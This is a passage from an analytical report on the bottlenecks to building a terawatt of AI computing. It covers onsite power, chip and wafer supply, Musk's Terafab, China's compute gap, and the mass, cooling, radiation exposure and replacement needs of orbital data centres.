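The land needed is about a tenth of the very sunny area that Epoch AI counts in the United States. Panels and batteries are also less of an obstacle than heavy-duty turbines. If AI companies bought every panel and battery made in a year, they could power about 110 to 125 GW of data centres, roughly twice what a year's heavy-duty turbines alone could supply. Panel factories, most of them Chinese, could make well over 1,000 GW of panels a year if they had the orders. According to figures in the Delaware Valley Journal, China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, 83% of it wind and solar. It connected 543 GW the following year.

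The generators are harder to get. A thousand gigawatts of backup would strain engine and turbine makers almost as much as running the data centres on gas alone. A developer could avoid needing backup generators by letting the data centre slow down in bad weather or by building several days of storage, but each extra day would take another 24 GWh of batteries, more than the original 16 GWh. American developers would also have to pay tariffs on imported panels. US factories could make 55 GW of panels a year in mid-2025, enough for 11 GW of data centres.

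### How much could all this supply in a year?

The ranges below are rough guesses for the United States around 2028. The first row is especially uncertain because few engine makers publish their output in gigawatts.

| Source | Possible supply per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small turbines and engines | 10 to 20 GW | Known orders and expansion plans |
| Fuel cells | 2 to 4 GW | Bloom's planned capacity, with some further growth |
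| Converted bitcoin mines | 2 to 3 GW | Conversions expected by 2028 |
| Flexible demand | 5 to 15 GW | Part of the Duke total, spread over several years |
| Off-grid solar | 0 to 11 GW | At most, all US panel production |
| Total | about 20 to 50 GW | |

Nishball and colleagues likewise expect that onsite equipment makers could supply tens of gigawatts a year by 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the market for such equipment at American data centres to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. That figure is a forecast of possible sales, not orders already placed. Even at 50 GW a year, reaching a terawatt would take 20 years.

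Confirmed projects come to much less. Nishball and colleagues count 26 GW of computing with onsite power by the end of 2030, and they expect unannounced projects to add a good deal more. For comparison, the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If every site needed as much generating capacity per gigawatt of computing as the one in Shackelford County, the 26 GW would require 43 GW of generating equipment.

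Nishball and colleagues point out that onsite power draws on six or seven separate supply chains, which are unlikely to run short all at once. But nearly every site needs transformers, switchgear, copper and electricians. Prefabricated sections can cut the labour on a building site by more than half, though workers still have to make the sections elsewhere. Turbine makers also compete with the aircraft industry for nickel alloys and yttrium, a metal whose export China controls.

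Gas could become the largest shared shortage. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, estimates that AI's expected growth would require the United States to produce 10 to 20% more gas, just as new export terminals will need about the same amount. A gigawatt of engines or small turbines burns roughly 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. A terawatt would burn about 200 billion, nearly twice what the United States produces. Solar farms would avoid most of that demand, but they need even more copper and switchgear.

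## Would there be enough chips to use a terawatt?

For AI to reach a terawatt in a few years, chip factories would have to expand even faster than turbine factories. The four-year path requires 454 GW of chips in its last year, about 23 times the 20 GW a year that, by Musk's estimate, the world was producing in March 2026. The three big turbine makers would need to grow about eightfold to power those chips. Moving to orbit would not ease the chip shortage, and satellites would add to it by needing spares, because nobody can replace a chip that fails there.

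### From wafer to processor

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines then cut the finished wafer into chips. Companies measure a fab's size in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production each month.

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI processors but don't make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC builds 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *Musk pressures chipmakers to speed up $25B factory* (2026). In 2026 the main AI processor families are all moving to TSMC's N3 process, which was previously used mostly for phone and personal computer chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

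An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips called DRAM, mounted right beside the processor so that data arrives quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in volume. HBM takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, and Chiam and colleagues expect the next generation to take nearly four times as many. Nishball and colleagues project that AI will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM capacity by 2027, up from 12% in 2023.

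Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a base with very fine wiring. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM limited production in 2025 more than the processor chips themselves did. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming less of a problem, partly because TSMC could send some of the work to other companies. Wafers and memory were still scarce.

Advanced processors and modern memory both depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin and turns them into a hot plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct that light onto a patterned mask and then onto the wafer, printing the circuit's finest details. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel have claimed all of its production through 2027, as Adrien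 Sánchez of the research firm Yole Group told EE Times.

### Why a new fab takes years

A fab's owner has to build a clean room, where filters remove nearly all the dust from the air and heavy foundations keep out vibration, before technicians can install the machines, often more than a thousand of them. Engineers must then qualify the process, which means proving that it reliably produces working chips. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. If a test batch fails, the engineers change something and may wait another three months to see whether it helped. Spending more money lets them run more test batches at once, but each batch still takes about as long.

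The whole sequence usually takes three to five years for an advanced fab, according to *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026). Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC lacked clean-room space and would not be able to meet demand for two years. They note that its investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. Nishball and colleagues expect some relief in 2032 to 2034, when TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan should be fully running and memory makers should have opened new fabs. Memory makers have the same reason as turbine makers to be careful, since a glut cost them billions of dollars in 2023.

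In the meantime, AI companies can take capacity from other customers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could make about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin processors, which at 3 kW each would use only about 2 GW. If sales of phones and computers fell by a quarter, the freed wafer capacity would increase HBM supply by only about a quarter. The memory saved would equal nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but HBM takes three times as many wafers for the same amount of memory.

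### How many wafers are in a terawatt?

Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing takes 354,000 wafer starts, counting processors, memory and packaging, with memory accounting for over 60%. A terawatt would therefore take 354 million wafer starts, or 21 times TSMC's yearly output of about 17 million.

The estimate implies that each wafer start supports about 2.8 kW. By Musk's rule of 3 kW per GB300, that is roughly one wafer start per processor, which seems high because a single N3 wafer holds enough chips for about six Rubin processors. Memory and packaging make up most of the difference. A chip design that drew more power for each wafer used would bring the total down:

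| Power per wafer start | Wafer starts for a terawatt | Years of TSMC's output | Yearly output of a fab starting a million wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 kW (present estimate) | 354 million | 21 | 34 GW |
| 5.6 kW | 177 million | 10.5 | 68 GW |
| 14 kW | 71 million | 4 | 170 GW |
| 28 kW | 35 million | 2 | 340 GW |

Using less HBM is the easiest way to move down the table. Nishball and colleagues think that orbital data centres will probably use small, specialised chips like those Tesla designs for its cars. If such chips used the same amount of memory per watt, but all of it ordinary DRAM, a gigawatt would need about 213,000 wafer starts and a terawatt about 13 years of TSMC's output. Nvidia, however, is adding more HBM to its processors. Rubin carries 50% more than the original Blackwell processors, and Chiam and colleagues expect its successor, Rubin Ultra, to carry about four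 times as much as Rubin.

A designer could also run each chip at a higher voltage so that it draws more power. That would make a terawatt easier to reach but less useful, because the chips would do less computing per watt.

Even at the most favourable rate in the table, a terawatt a year would need twice TSMC's present output. The 100 GW a year that SpaceX hopes to launch would also need twice that output at the present rate. Building up a terawatt over 15 to 20 years is more realistic, and Nishball and colleagues say the numbers then work "but only barely". That would take 18 to 24 million wafers a year, more than TSMC makes now, and many of the early chips would need replacing before the last ones arrived.

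Counting EUV machines gives a similar answer. Suppose a gigawatt needs 52,000 N3 wafers with 20 EUV exposures each and 212,000 memory wafers with five each, or 2.1 million exposures in total. If one machine can do about a million a year, each gigawatt of yearly chip production needs at least two machines. The 48 that ASML shipped in 2025 could then support at most 24 GW a year of additional production, even if none of them made chips for phones or ordinary computers. A terawatt a year would need over 2,000 machines, or more than 40 years of shipments at the 2025 rate. ASML can expand, but its specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, would have to expand too.

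The time it takes to bring new fabs into production is a bigger obstacle than price. Nishball and colleagues value the wafers for a gigawatt of AI capacity at about $3 billion, a quarter of what that capacity can earn in a year, so AI companies could pay twice as much for wafers and still want more. High prices should eventually lead chipmakers to build more fabs, but a fab approved at the end of 2026 will probably not produce many chips before 2030.

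### Are chips still scarcer than power?

In June 2026, Nishball and colleagues judged that chips were scarcer than power. They expected that over the next few years, data centres would have tens of gigawatts more capacity than the available chips could fill. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2026, in remarks quoted by Stratechery, that cloud companies had told him they started working on their power supply five or six years earlier and now considered TSMC's silicon the bottleneck. TSMC benefits from seeming indispensable, but Wei was also admitting that it couldn't meet demand.

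The evidence from late 2026 is less direct. In December, 史 still described memory chips as scarce worldwide. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's forecast that processors would be piling up by then for lack of electricity, since companies that couldn't plug in their processors would soon order less memory. Texas stopped new grid connections in August and the wait for turbines kept growing, but those delays mostly affect sites due to open in 2028 or later. Chips were therefore probably still the tighter limit worldwide at the end of 2026, although some American sites may have had chips and no power. The balance could shift again by 2028.

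### Can Terafab close the gap?

Musk argues that Tesla and SpaceX need Terafab, their joint chip plant, because existing chipmakers could not meet demand even at full output. He has also told Tesla's investors that memory is an even bigger limit than processors. The estimates above support both points.

Under the plan, Terafab would begin at 100,000 wafer starts a month and grow to a million, about 68% of TSMC's present capacity. TSMC took three decades to get that big. Terafab would make, package and test processors and memory on one site with 100 million square feet of floor space. The plant itself would draw more than 10 GW.

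Yet by the same estimate of 354,000 wafers per gigawatt, Terafab would produce chips for only 3.4 GW a year at its starting size and 34 GW at full size. If it bought all its memory elsewhere, it could reach about 85 GW, but other companies would have to supply 18 million memory wafers a year. Reaching a terawatt a year would take about 30 full-size Terafabs. Still, 34 GW a year would be more than the world's AI chip production in early 2026.

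Budgets for the project vary widely. Musk gave a figure of $20 billion to $25 billion in March. Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, gave $55 billion in June, and Jin (2026), in *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab*, reported in August that the total could reach $119 billion. An advanced fab costs very roughly $28 billion for every 50,000 wafers a month of capacity. At that price, $119 billion would buy capacity for about 210,000 wafers a month, or 7 GW of chips a year, and capacity for a million a month would cost more than $500 billion. Memory fabs are cheaper, so the true figure could be much lower. In October Musk said Terafab could eventually cost over $100 billion, but Tesla and SpaceX had not settled who would pay for what, according to Prior (2026), in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker*.

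The Terafab project has made progress. Intel joined in April. Tesla is building a research fab in Austin for roughly $3 billion, with capacity for a few thousand wafers a month. SpaceX is handling the first phase of the main plant in Grimes County, Texas (24/7 Wall St., *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"*, 2026). In July, Musk confirmed equipment orders for the research fab (Chen, *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab, targets in-house chip production*, 2026). By late September, builders had poured concrete foundations in Texas (Jin, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, 2026). The team has grown to nearly 300 people, many of whom came from TSMC and Intel.

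In October Musk told SpaceX's investors that the research fab should have a working test chip in May or June 2027. The chip would consist of simple memory circuits that chipmakers use to check a new process (InternetUA's *Маск планує запустити серійне виробництво чипів Terafab у 2028 році* (2026)). He said volume production should follow in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. Musk called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

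Six weeks later, the schedule was already slipping. ASML postponed delivery of an EUV machine from December to early 2027 because the building wasn't ready, 史 reports. The Terafab team had told ASML in the summer that it might buy 100 machines between 2027 and 2030. Even if all of those were EUV machines, they would support at most 50 GW a year. ASML has left such large orders out of its production forecasts because people inside the company consider the plan too ambitious. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Musk was very serious about Terafab but warned that equipment supply was already under strain, according to IO+.

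Experience is harder to acquire than machines. Nishball and colleagues point out that Tesla has no chipmaking process of its own, while the established companies have refined theirs for decades. They think Terafab's only realistic path is to license one, as the Japanese start-up Rapidus did with IBM's. Rapidus broke ground in 2023, made its first test transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. That timeline makes a Terafab test chip in 2027 look plausible, but it also suggests that volume production takes about four years from groundbreaking, which for Terafab would mean 2030.

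Terafab has licensed Intel's newest process, 14A, and Musk's team will build and run the plant itself, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). But 14A is not yet in production. Intel expects trial runs in the second half of 2027 and, if all goes well, volume production in 2028, so Terafab hopes to master the process at almost the same time as Intel.

Making memory requires a separate licence. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold thousands of patents and make nearly all the world's HBM, so they have little reason to help a rival. Terafab has discussed partnerships with memory makers, but Nishball and colleagues think it would do better to sign long-term supply contracts or invest in an existing company's fabs.

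According to Prior, Intel may make Tesla's chips in its own factories if Terafab falls further behind, and the two companies have discussed this option. Sánchez had told EE Times that the project was probably an expansion of Intel with Musk's companies as its main customers. Intel has a trained workforce and its own EUV machines, so using its factories could deliver chips sooner, but the project would be much smaller than one making a million wafers a month.

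### China has the power but not the chips

China added about 14 times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Yet it has just over 24 GW of data centres, compared with 56 GW in the United States (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). US export controls limit the AI chips and HBM that China can buy, and ASML cannot sell it EUV machines.

The chipmaker Huawei owns one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's older H100 processors. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much computing equipment the buildings could hold.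 They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. SpaceX's Colossus II has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger.

The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus II. Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing equipment at 170 MW, which works out to the computing power of about 480 Nvidia H100s per megawatt. A rack of Nvidia GB300s provides the equivalent of about 1,300 per megawatt, so a terawatt of Huawei's present chips would do just over a third as much computing as a terawatt of Nvidia's. China can generate the extra power, but it can't make enough chips to use it. Somala and Bye (2026),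 in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei is currently limited most by its supply of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. By then the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will matter more. Horinger should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus II has now.

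## How much mass would a terawatt of computing in orbit need?

A terawatt of computing in orbit would weigh about 10 million tonnes if SpaceX reaches its target of 100 kW of computing per tonne of satellite. At the 70 kW per tonne of SpaceX's first design, it would weigh about 14 million tonnes. Outside estimates range from about 23 to 50 kW per tonne, which would mean 20 to 44 million tonnes. Solar panels, radiators and computers make up most of that mass. The satellites also wear out, so the operator would have to replace at least a fifth of the fleet every year.

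### The parts of an orbital data centre

SpaceX unveiled its planned AI1 satellite in June 2026. News reports have given its computing power as both 120 and 150 kW. SpaceX's *STARMIND*, a web page about the satellites, gives 150 kW as the peak and 120 kW as the average, so 120 kW is the better measure of capacity. Musk compared AI1's power to that of a rack of Nvidia GB300s, according to TechSpot (2026).

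Unfolded, AI1 is 20 metres tall and 70 metres wide, and most of that is solar array. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* reports that the array produces 150 kW at 250 watts per square metre, which implies an area of 600 square metres. The chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat. A pump circulates liquid past the chips and out to the radiator, whose thin panels give off the heat as infrared light.

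A battery keeps the satellite running when it passes through Earth's shadow. Thrusters counter the faint drag of the upper atmosphere, steer the satellite around debris and bring it down at the end of its life. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites use thrusters that push out argon with an electric field, and AI1 could use similar ones.

Laser links connect the satellites to each other and to Starlink, which passes the results to the ground. The speed of these links limits what kind of work the satellites can do. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts today's commercial laser links at 1 to 100 gigabits per second in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). That is plenty for answering users' requests, since a single satellite can handle each one, but far too little for training a large model, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results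 at every step. Google hopes to reach 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits per second by flying satellites within a kilometre or so of each other, but the satellites would have to hold formation very precisely.

### An orbit that is almost always in sunlight

AI1 would fly in a sun-synchronous orbit along the line between day and night, called a dawn-dusk orbit. The orbit passes close to both poles, and to keep facing the Sun, its plane has to turn by about one degree a day as Earth moves around the Sun. The pull of Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane without using fuel, and does so at the required rate if the orbit is tilted 97 to 99 degrees from the equator at altitudes of 500 to 1,000 km.

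The tilt of Earth's axis still causes some eclipses. At its planned altitude of 600 km, AI1 would spend up to about 20 minutes of each orbit in darkness during roughly three months of the year. This is more darkness than the 35 minutes a day that Nishball and colleagues allow. Running 120 kW for 20 minutes takes 40 kWh, which requires 200 to 270 kg of ordinary lithium-ion batteries. The satellite could carry fewer batteries if it slowed its chips during eclipses.

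Forethought estimates that a panel in this orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The true ratio is probably near the top of that range or slightly above it. Manufacturers rate panels in test sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre, but Forethought seems to have applied ground capacity factors to the 1,361 watts in space, which overstates output on the ground. A panel that averages 25% of its rating on the ground gets the equivalent of 250 watts of sunlight per square metre. In orbit it would average about 1,290 watts, or about five times as much, which is close to what SpaceX claims.

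### How large a radiator?

Air and water carry heat away from a data centre on the ground. In a vacuum, the only way to lose heat is to radiate it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the area, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator and about 0.92 for white spacecraft paint. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a radiator 10% hotter in kelvins gives off 46% more heat.

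A white-painted panel at 20°C (293 kelvins) radiates 385 watts per square metre from each face, or 770 watts from both. If one face points at the Sun, each square metre of panel also absorbs about 123 watts of direct sunlight, 9 watts of sunlight reflected from Earth and 53 watts of infrared from Earth, leaving a net loss of 585 watts. Forethought originally gave 633 watts because it had counted only about a tenth of the infrared from Earth. It accepted a correction from a reader, who pointed out that a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well.

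At 585 watts per square metre, a 120 kW satellite needs 205 square metres of radiator. A terawatt needs 1,710 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Greater London. A hotter radiator can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Net heat lost per square metre | Area for 120 kW | Area for a terawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 585 W | 205 m² | 1,710 km² |
| 40°C | 820 W | 147 m² | 1,220 km² |
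| 60°C | 1,100 W | 109 m² | 910 km² |
| 80°C | 1,440 W | 84 m² | 700 km² |

The chips limit how hot the coolant can be. Forethought says that modern processors automatically slow down at around 83 to 85°C and that the coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. It puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40 to 60°C.

The consulting firm BCG gives the area of SpaceX's radiators as 110 square metres. To shed 120 kW, a radiator of that size would have to run at about 60°C, which is the temperature limit. If it flew edge-on to the Sun, it would absorb almost no direct sunlight and could run at about 51°C, comfortably below the limit. Even edge-on, it would have to run at nearly 70°C to shed the 150 kW peak, so AI1 probably can't hold its peak for long.

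BCG's own estimate is much larger, at 400 square metres for 100 kW, or 250 watts per square metre. That is roughly what a panel at room temperature would radiate from one face. The gap between the BCG and SpaceX figures may therefore come more from differences in temperature and the number of radiating faces than from any new technology.

### How heavy a radiator?

At 100 kW per tonne, a satellite has a total mass budget of 10 kg per kilowatt. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, shed 13 watts of heat per kilogram, which works out to 77 kg per kilowatt. Radiators that heavy would take up nearly eight times the whole budget before SpaceX added any chips or solar panels.

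These radiators are a poor guide to what is possible, though. Nishball and colleagues give the radiators' capacity as 70 kW from 325 square metres, or 215 watts per square metre, which implies a mass of about 16 kg per square metre. The ammonia coolant returns at around −40°C, so they radiate weakly. Forethought would use carbon fibre panels that weigh 2.4 to 3.6 kg per square metre, including the plumbing, and run them at 20 to 40°C.

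| Radiator | Heat lost per kg | Mass per kW | Share of a 10 kg budget | Mass for a terawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | 13 W | 77 kg | 770% | 77 million tonnes |
| NASA carbon panels, tested on the ground | about 90 W | 11 kg | 110% | 11 million tonnes |
| Forethought, cautious design | 170 W | 5.9 kg | 59% | 5.9 million tonnes |
| Forethought, optimistic design | 360 W | 2.8 kg | 28% | 2.8 million tonnes |

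Correcting for Earth's infrared would lower Forethought's range slightly, to about 160 to 340 watts per kilogram. Nobody has flown radiators this light at close to the necessary size. Forethought inferred the 90 watts per kilogram for NASA's panels from a test in which they performed about seven times as well as metal fins for their weight. The tested hardware is therefore two to four times too heavy for Forethought's designs, but closing the gap requires thinner panels and higher temperatures and no new physics.

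Protecting satellites from debris could add some mass back. A pebble-sized hole in a solar panel would reduce its power slightly, but a hole in a coolant pipe could disable the satellite. Armouring the pipes or splitting the coolant loop into sections with valves would make the radiator heavier. Forethought notes that SpaceX has had no confirmed Starlink failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, but that record may not carry over to satellites with large, thin panels full of liquid.

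### Kilowatts per tonne

Most estimates of satellite mass have to be inferred from estimates of launch cost. BCG calculates that launching a gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram would cost $30 billion, which implies 20,000 tonnes per gigawatt, or 50 kW per tonne. Nishball and colleagues allow $1.6 million to launch a 30.5 kW satellite at today's prices of $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, which implies a mass of about a tonne, or 30 kW per tonne.

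In Forethought's cautious scenario, the radiators weigh 5.7 kg per kilowatt and make up 13% of the satellite's mass, so the whole satellite weighs 44 kg per kilowatt. In its middle scenario, the radiators weigh 2.8 kg per kilowatt and make up 8% of the mass, so the satellite weighs 35 kg per kilowatt.

| Source | Computing per tonne | Mass per kW | Mass for 100 GW | Mass for a terawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
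| Musk's assumption | 100 kW | 10 kg | 1 million tonnes | 10 million tonnes |
| AI1, as SpaceX gives it | 70 kW | 14 kg | 1.4 million tonnes | 14 million tonnes |
| BCG | 50 kW | 20 kg | 2 million tonnes | 20 million tonnes |
| Nishball and colleagues | 30 kW | 33 kg | 3.3 million tonnes | 33 million tonnes |
| Forethought | 23 to 29 kW | 35 to 44 kg | 3.5 to 4.4 million tonnes | 35 to 44 million tonnes |

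The number of rocket launches rises in proportion, so the choice of row matters as much as how often the rockets fly.

Part of the gap comes from the servers. Nishball and colleagues base their 2026 satellite on two nearly standard servers. Manufacturers build these to stand on concrete floors, where weight matters little. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of Nvidia's newest rack redesigned for orbit. It has the same 72 Rubin processors, but a circuit board down the middle replaces the internal cables. It weighs about half a tonne, a third as much as the ground version, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

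In a 120 kW satellite, half a tonne is 4.2 kg per kilowatt, compared with 12.5 kg for the ordinary rack. If Nishball and colleagues assume servers about as heavy as that rack, the redesign would cut their 33 kg per kilowatt to about 25 kg, or 40 kW per tonne. The half tonne almost certainly excludes the rest of the spacecraft. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) says that the one-third target applies only to the computing package, and Nvidia leaves the solar arrays, cooling and communications to its partners.

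### Does AI1's mass add up?

SpaceX doesn't say whether AI1's 70 kW per tonne refers to average or peak power. If it is average power, the satellite weighs 1.7 tonnes. If it is peak power, the satellite weighs 2.1 tonnes and averages only 56 kW of computing per tonne, not much more than BCG's estimate.

Forethought's figures for the mass of solar arrays and radiators allow a rough check. The lighter array in the table below is a stripped-down design that has not been built, and the heavier one matches the array on SpaceX's next Starlink satellite.

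| Part of AI1 | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array, 600 m² | 710 kg | 1,290 kg |
| Radiator, 110 m² | 260 kg | 400 kg |
| Computer (Kyber Galaxy) | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| Battery for a 20-minute eclipse | 200 kg | 270 kg |
| Total | 1,670 kg | 2,460 kg |

The totals leave out the frame, lasers, thrusters, propellant and radiation shielding. Even with the lightest parts, a 1.7-tonne satellite would have almost no mass left for these, while a 2.1-tonne satellite would have over 400 kg, which might be enough. So AI1's mass is believable if SpaceX can build arrays far lighter than Starlink's and if the 70 kW is peak power. With Starlink's current arrays, AI1 would be heavier than SpaceX says.

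Musk's 100 kW per tonne, or 10 kg per kilowatt, is harder to reach. The light array, light radiator and Kyber Galaxy already come to about 12 kg per kilowatt of average computing. A later design would have to cut the mass of all three further, perhaps with much thinner solar cells and chips that can run hotter. Larger satellites would save some mass per kilowatt, because one set of lasers and control electronics could serve more computing, but the mass of arrays and radiators grows in proportion to power.

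A terawatt would also take more than eight million AI1 satellites. SpaceX applied in early 2026 to launch up to a million, which could generate 120 GW according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). Nishball and colleagues cite estimates that all of low orbit has room for between 100,000 and a little over a million satellites, and the dawn-dusk orbit is only a small part of that space. A terawatt would therefore need far larger satellites, or far denser traffic than anyone has managed.

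### What has flown

The largest planned satellites have not flown yet. In an August post quoted by KOCPC (2026), Musk wrote that the first redesigned Nvidia rack would reach orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028". SpaceX is building a factory for AI satellites in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes to start making and launching thousands of them as soon as late 2027.

In 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60 kg test satellite with one Nvidia H100 processor. It ran one of Google's small open models and trained a very small one, which showed that an ordinary data centre chip can work in orbit. An H100 draws at most 0.7 kW, so Starcloud-1 carried about 12 kW of computing per tonne, a sixth of the figure SpaceX gives for AI1. Tiny satellites always do badly on this measure, because even the smallest needs a frame, a radio and a control system. In China, the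 Three-Body Computing Constellation has launched 12 satellites and run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on them.

On 1 October 2026, Google launched the first satellite of its Suncatcher project, which is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's own AI chips. The chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool down, according to *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026). Google put them in a ready-made satellite from Planet Labs to get them into orbit sooner, so we can infer little from that limit about a satellite with a proper radiator. But no one has yet demonstrated a satellite that can cool even 100 kW of AI chips around the clock. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 and eventually to fly groups of more than 80.

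### Radiation

Fast particles affect chips in two ways. Over years, they build up electric charge in the transistors' insulating layers until the transistors stop switching properly. A single particle can also flip a bit in memory, which corrupts data but leaves the hardware intact.

Google tested the slow damage with a proton beam on the ground. At 550 km, behind 10 mm of aluminium, a chip would receive about 750 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in five years. The chips' high-bandwidth memory first malfunctioned at 2,000 rads, and nothing failed permanently up to 15,000. Forethought says the particle flux rises about tenfold for every 300 km of altitude, so AI1, at 600 km, would receive perhaps 1,100 rads in five years, a little more than half the dose at which the memory first malfunctioned. At 800 km the memory could reach that dose within one or two years.

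Maxwell reports that Google later repeated some of the tests because the original setup had shielded the chips better than a satellite would. Thicker shielding is possible, but it adds mass. The 20 mm shell in Forethought's example weighs 400 kg and protects $9 million of chips, or about 350 kW at Forethought's hardware prices. The shell adds roughly 1 kg per kilowatt, a tenth of Musk's mass budget.

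Bit flips seem manageable when chips are answering requests. Error-correcting memory fixes nearly all of them, and reported rates for the rest range from one error in a million operations to one in 10 million. Bit flips are a bigger problem in a long training run on thousands of chips, because one undetected error can spread to every chip.

### Chips that nobody can replace

When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 processors, hardware failed 419 times in 54 days. About half the failures involved the processors or their memory, a rate equivalent to about 9% of processors a year. On the ground, a technician replaces a failed processor, but in orbit it stays in place and its share of the solar array and radiator goes unused.

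Forethought uses the same 9% annual failure rate for orbit, so only 62% of the chips would still work after five years. This may be too pessimistic. Nishball and colleagues say that 3 to 6% of processors on the ground need human attention each year, which would leave 73 to 86% after five years. They also allow for 20% spares in orbit. There is also no dust or humidity in orbit. But launch shakes the hardware hard, radiation causes additional failures, and a broken pump or power supply could disable all 72 processors at once. Nobody will know which rate is closer until a large satellite has flown for a few years.

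Ordinary silicon solar cells degrade at a similar rate in orbit, losing about 8% of their output a year in Forethought's model. An operator who wanted full power after five years would have to launch an array about 50% larger. But if 9% of the chips fail each year, the power they need falls at least as fast as the array's output, so the extra capacity is unnecessary. Forethought doesn't include this reduction, which would cut the mass of the lightest array in its model from 8.4 to 5.6 kg per kilowatt.

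### Replacing the fleet

If satellites last five years, keeping a terawatt in orbit would require launching 200 GW of them a year. Each year's satellites would weigh 2 million tonnes at Musk's 100 kW per tonne, 2.9 million at AI1's 70 kW, and 6.7 million at the 30 kW implied by Nishball and colleagues.

Those amounts would maintain a terawatt of chips in orbit, including those that have failed. If 9% of chips fail each year and the fleet has an even mix of ages, about 80% work at any time. To keep a terawatt working, the operator would need 1.25 TW in orbit and would have to launch 250 GW a year, which is 2.5 million tonnes even at 100 kW per tonne. SpaceX's planned fleet would level off at 500 GW, of which about 400 GW would work.

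Old satellites normally burn up in the atmosphere, which leaves aluminium oxide behind. Forethought estimates that even 100 GW in orbit would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the large constellations now planned, and some researchers worry that this could damage the ozone layer. Moving old satellites to a higher parking orbit would avoid the problem but take more propellant, which would add mass.

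Doubling the lifetime would halve the replacement rate. Nishball and colleagues assume that satellites launched from 2032 will last ten years because robots will repair them, but BCG thinks routine repair in orbit is more than a decade away. An operator might not want to keep satellites that long anyway. Forethought expects new chips to do five to ten times as much work per watt every few years, so a ten-year-old satellite would take up a good orbit while doing very little of the fleet's computing.

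## How many rocket launches would that take, and what limits them?

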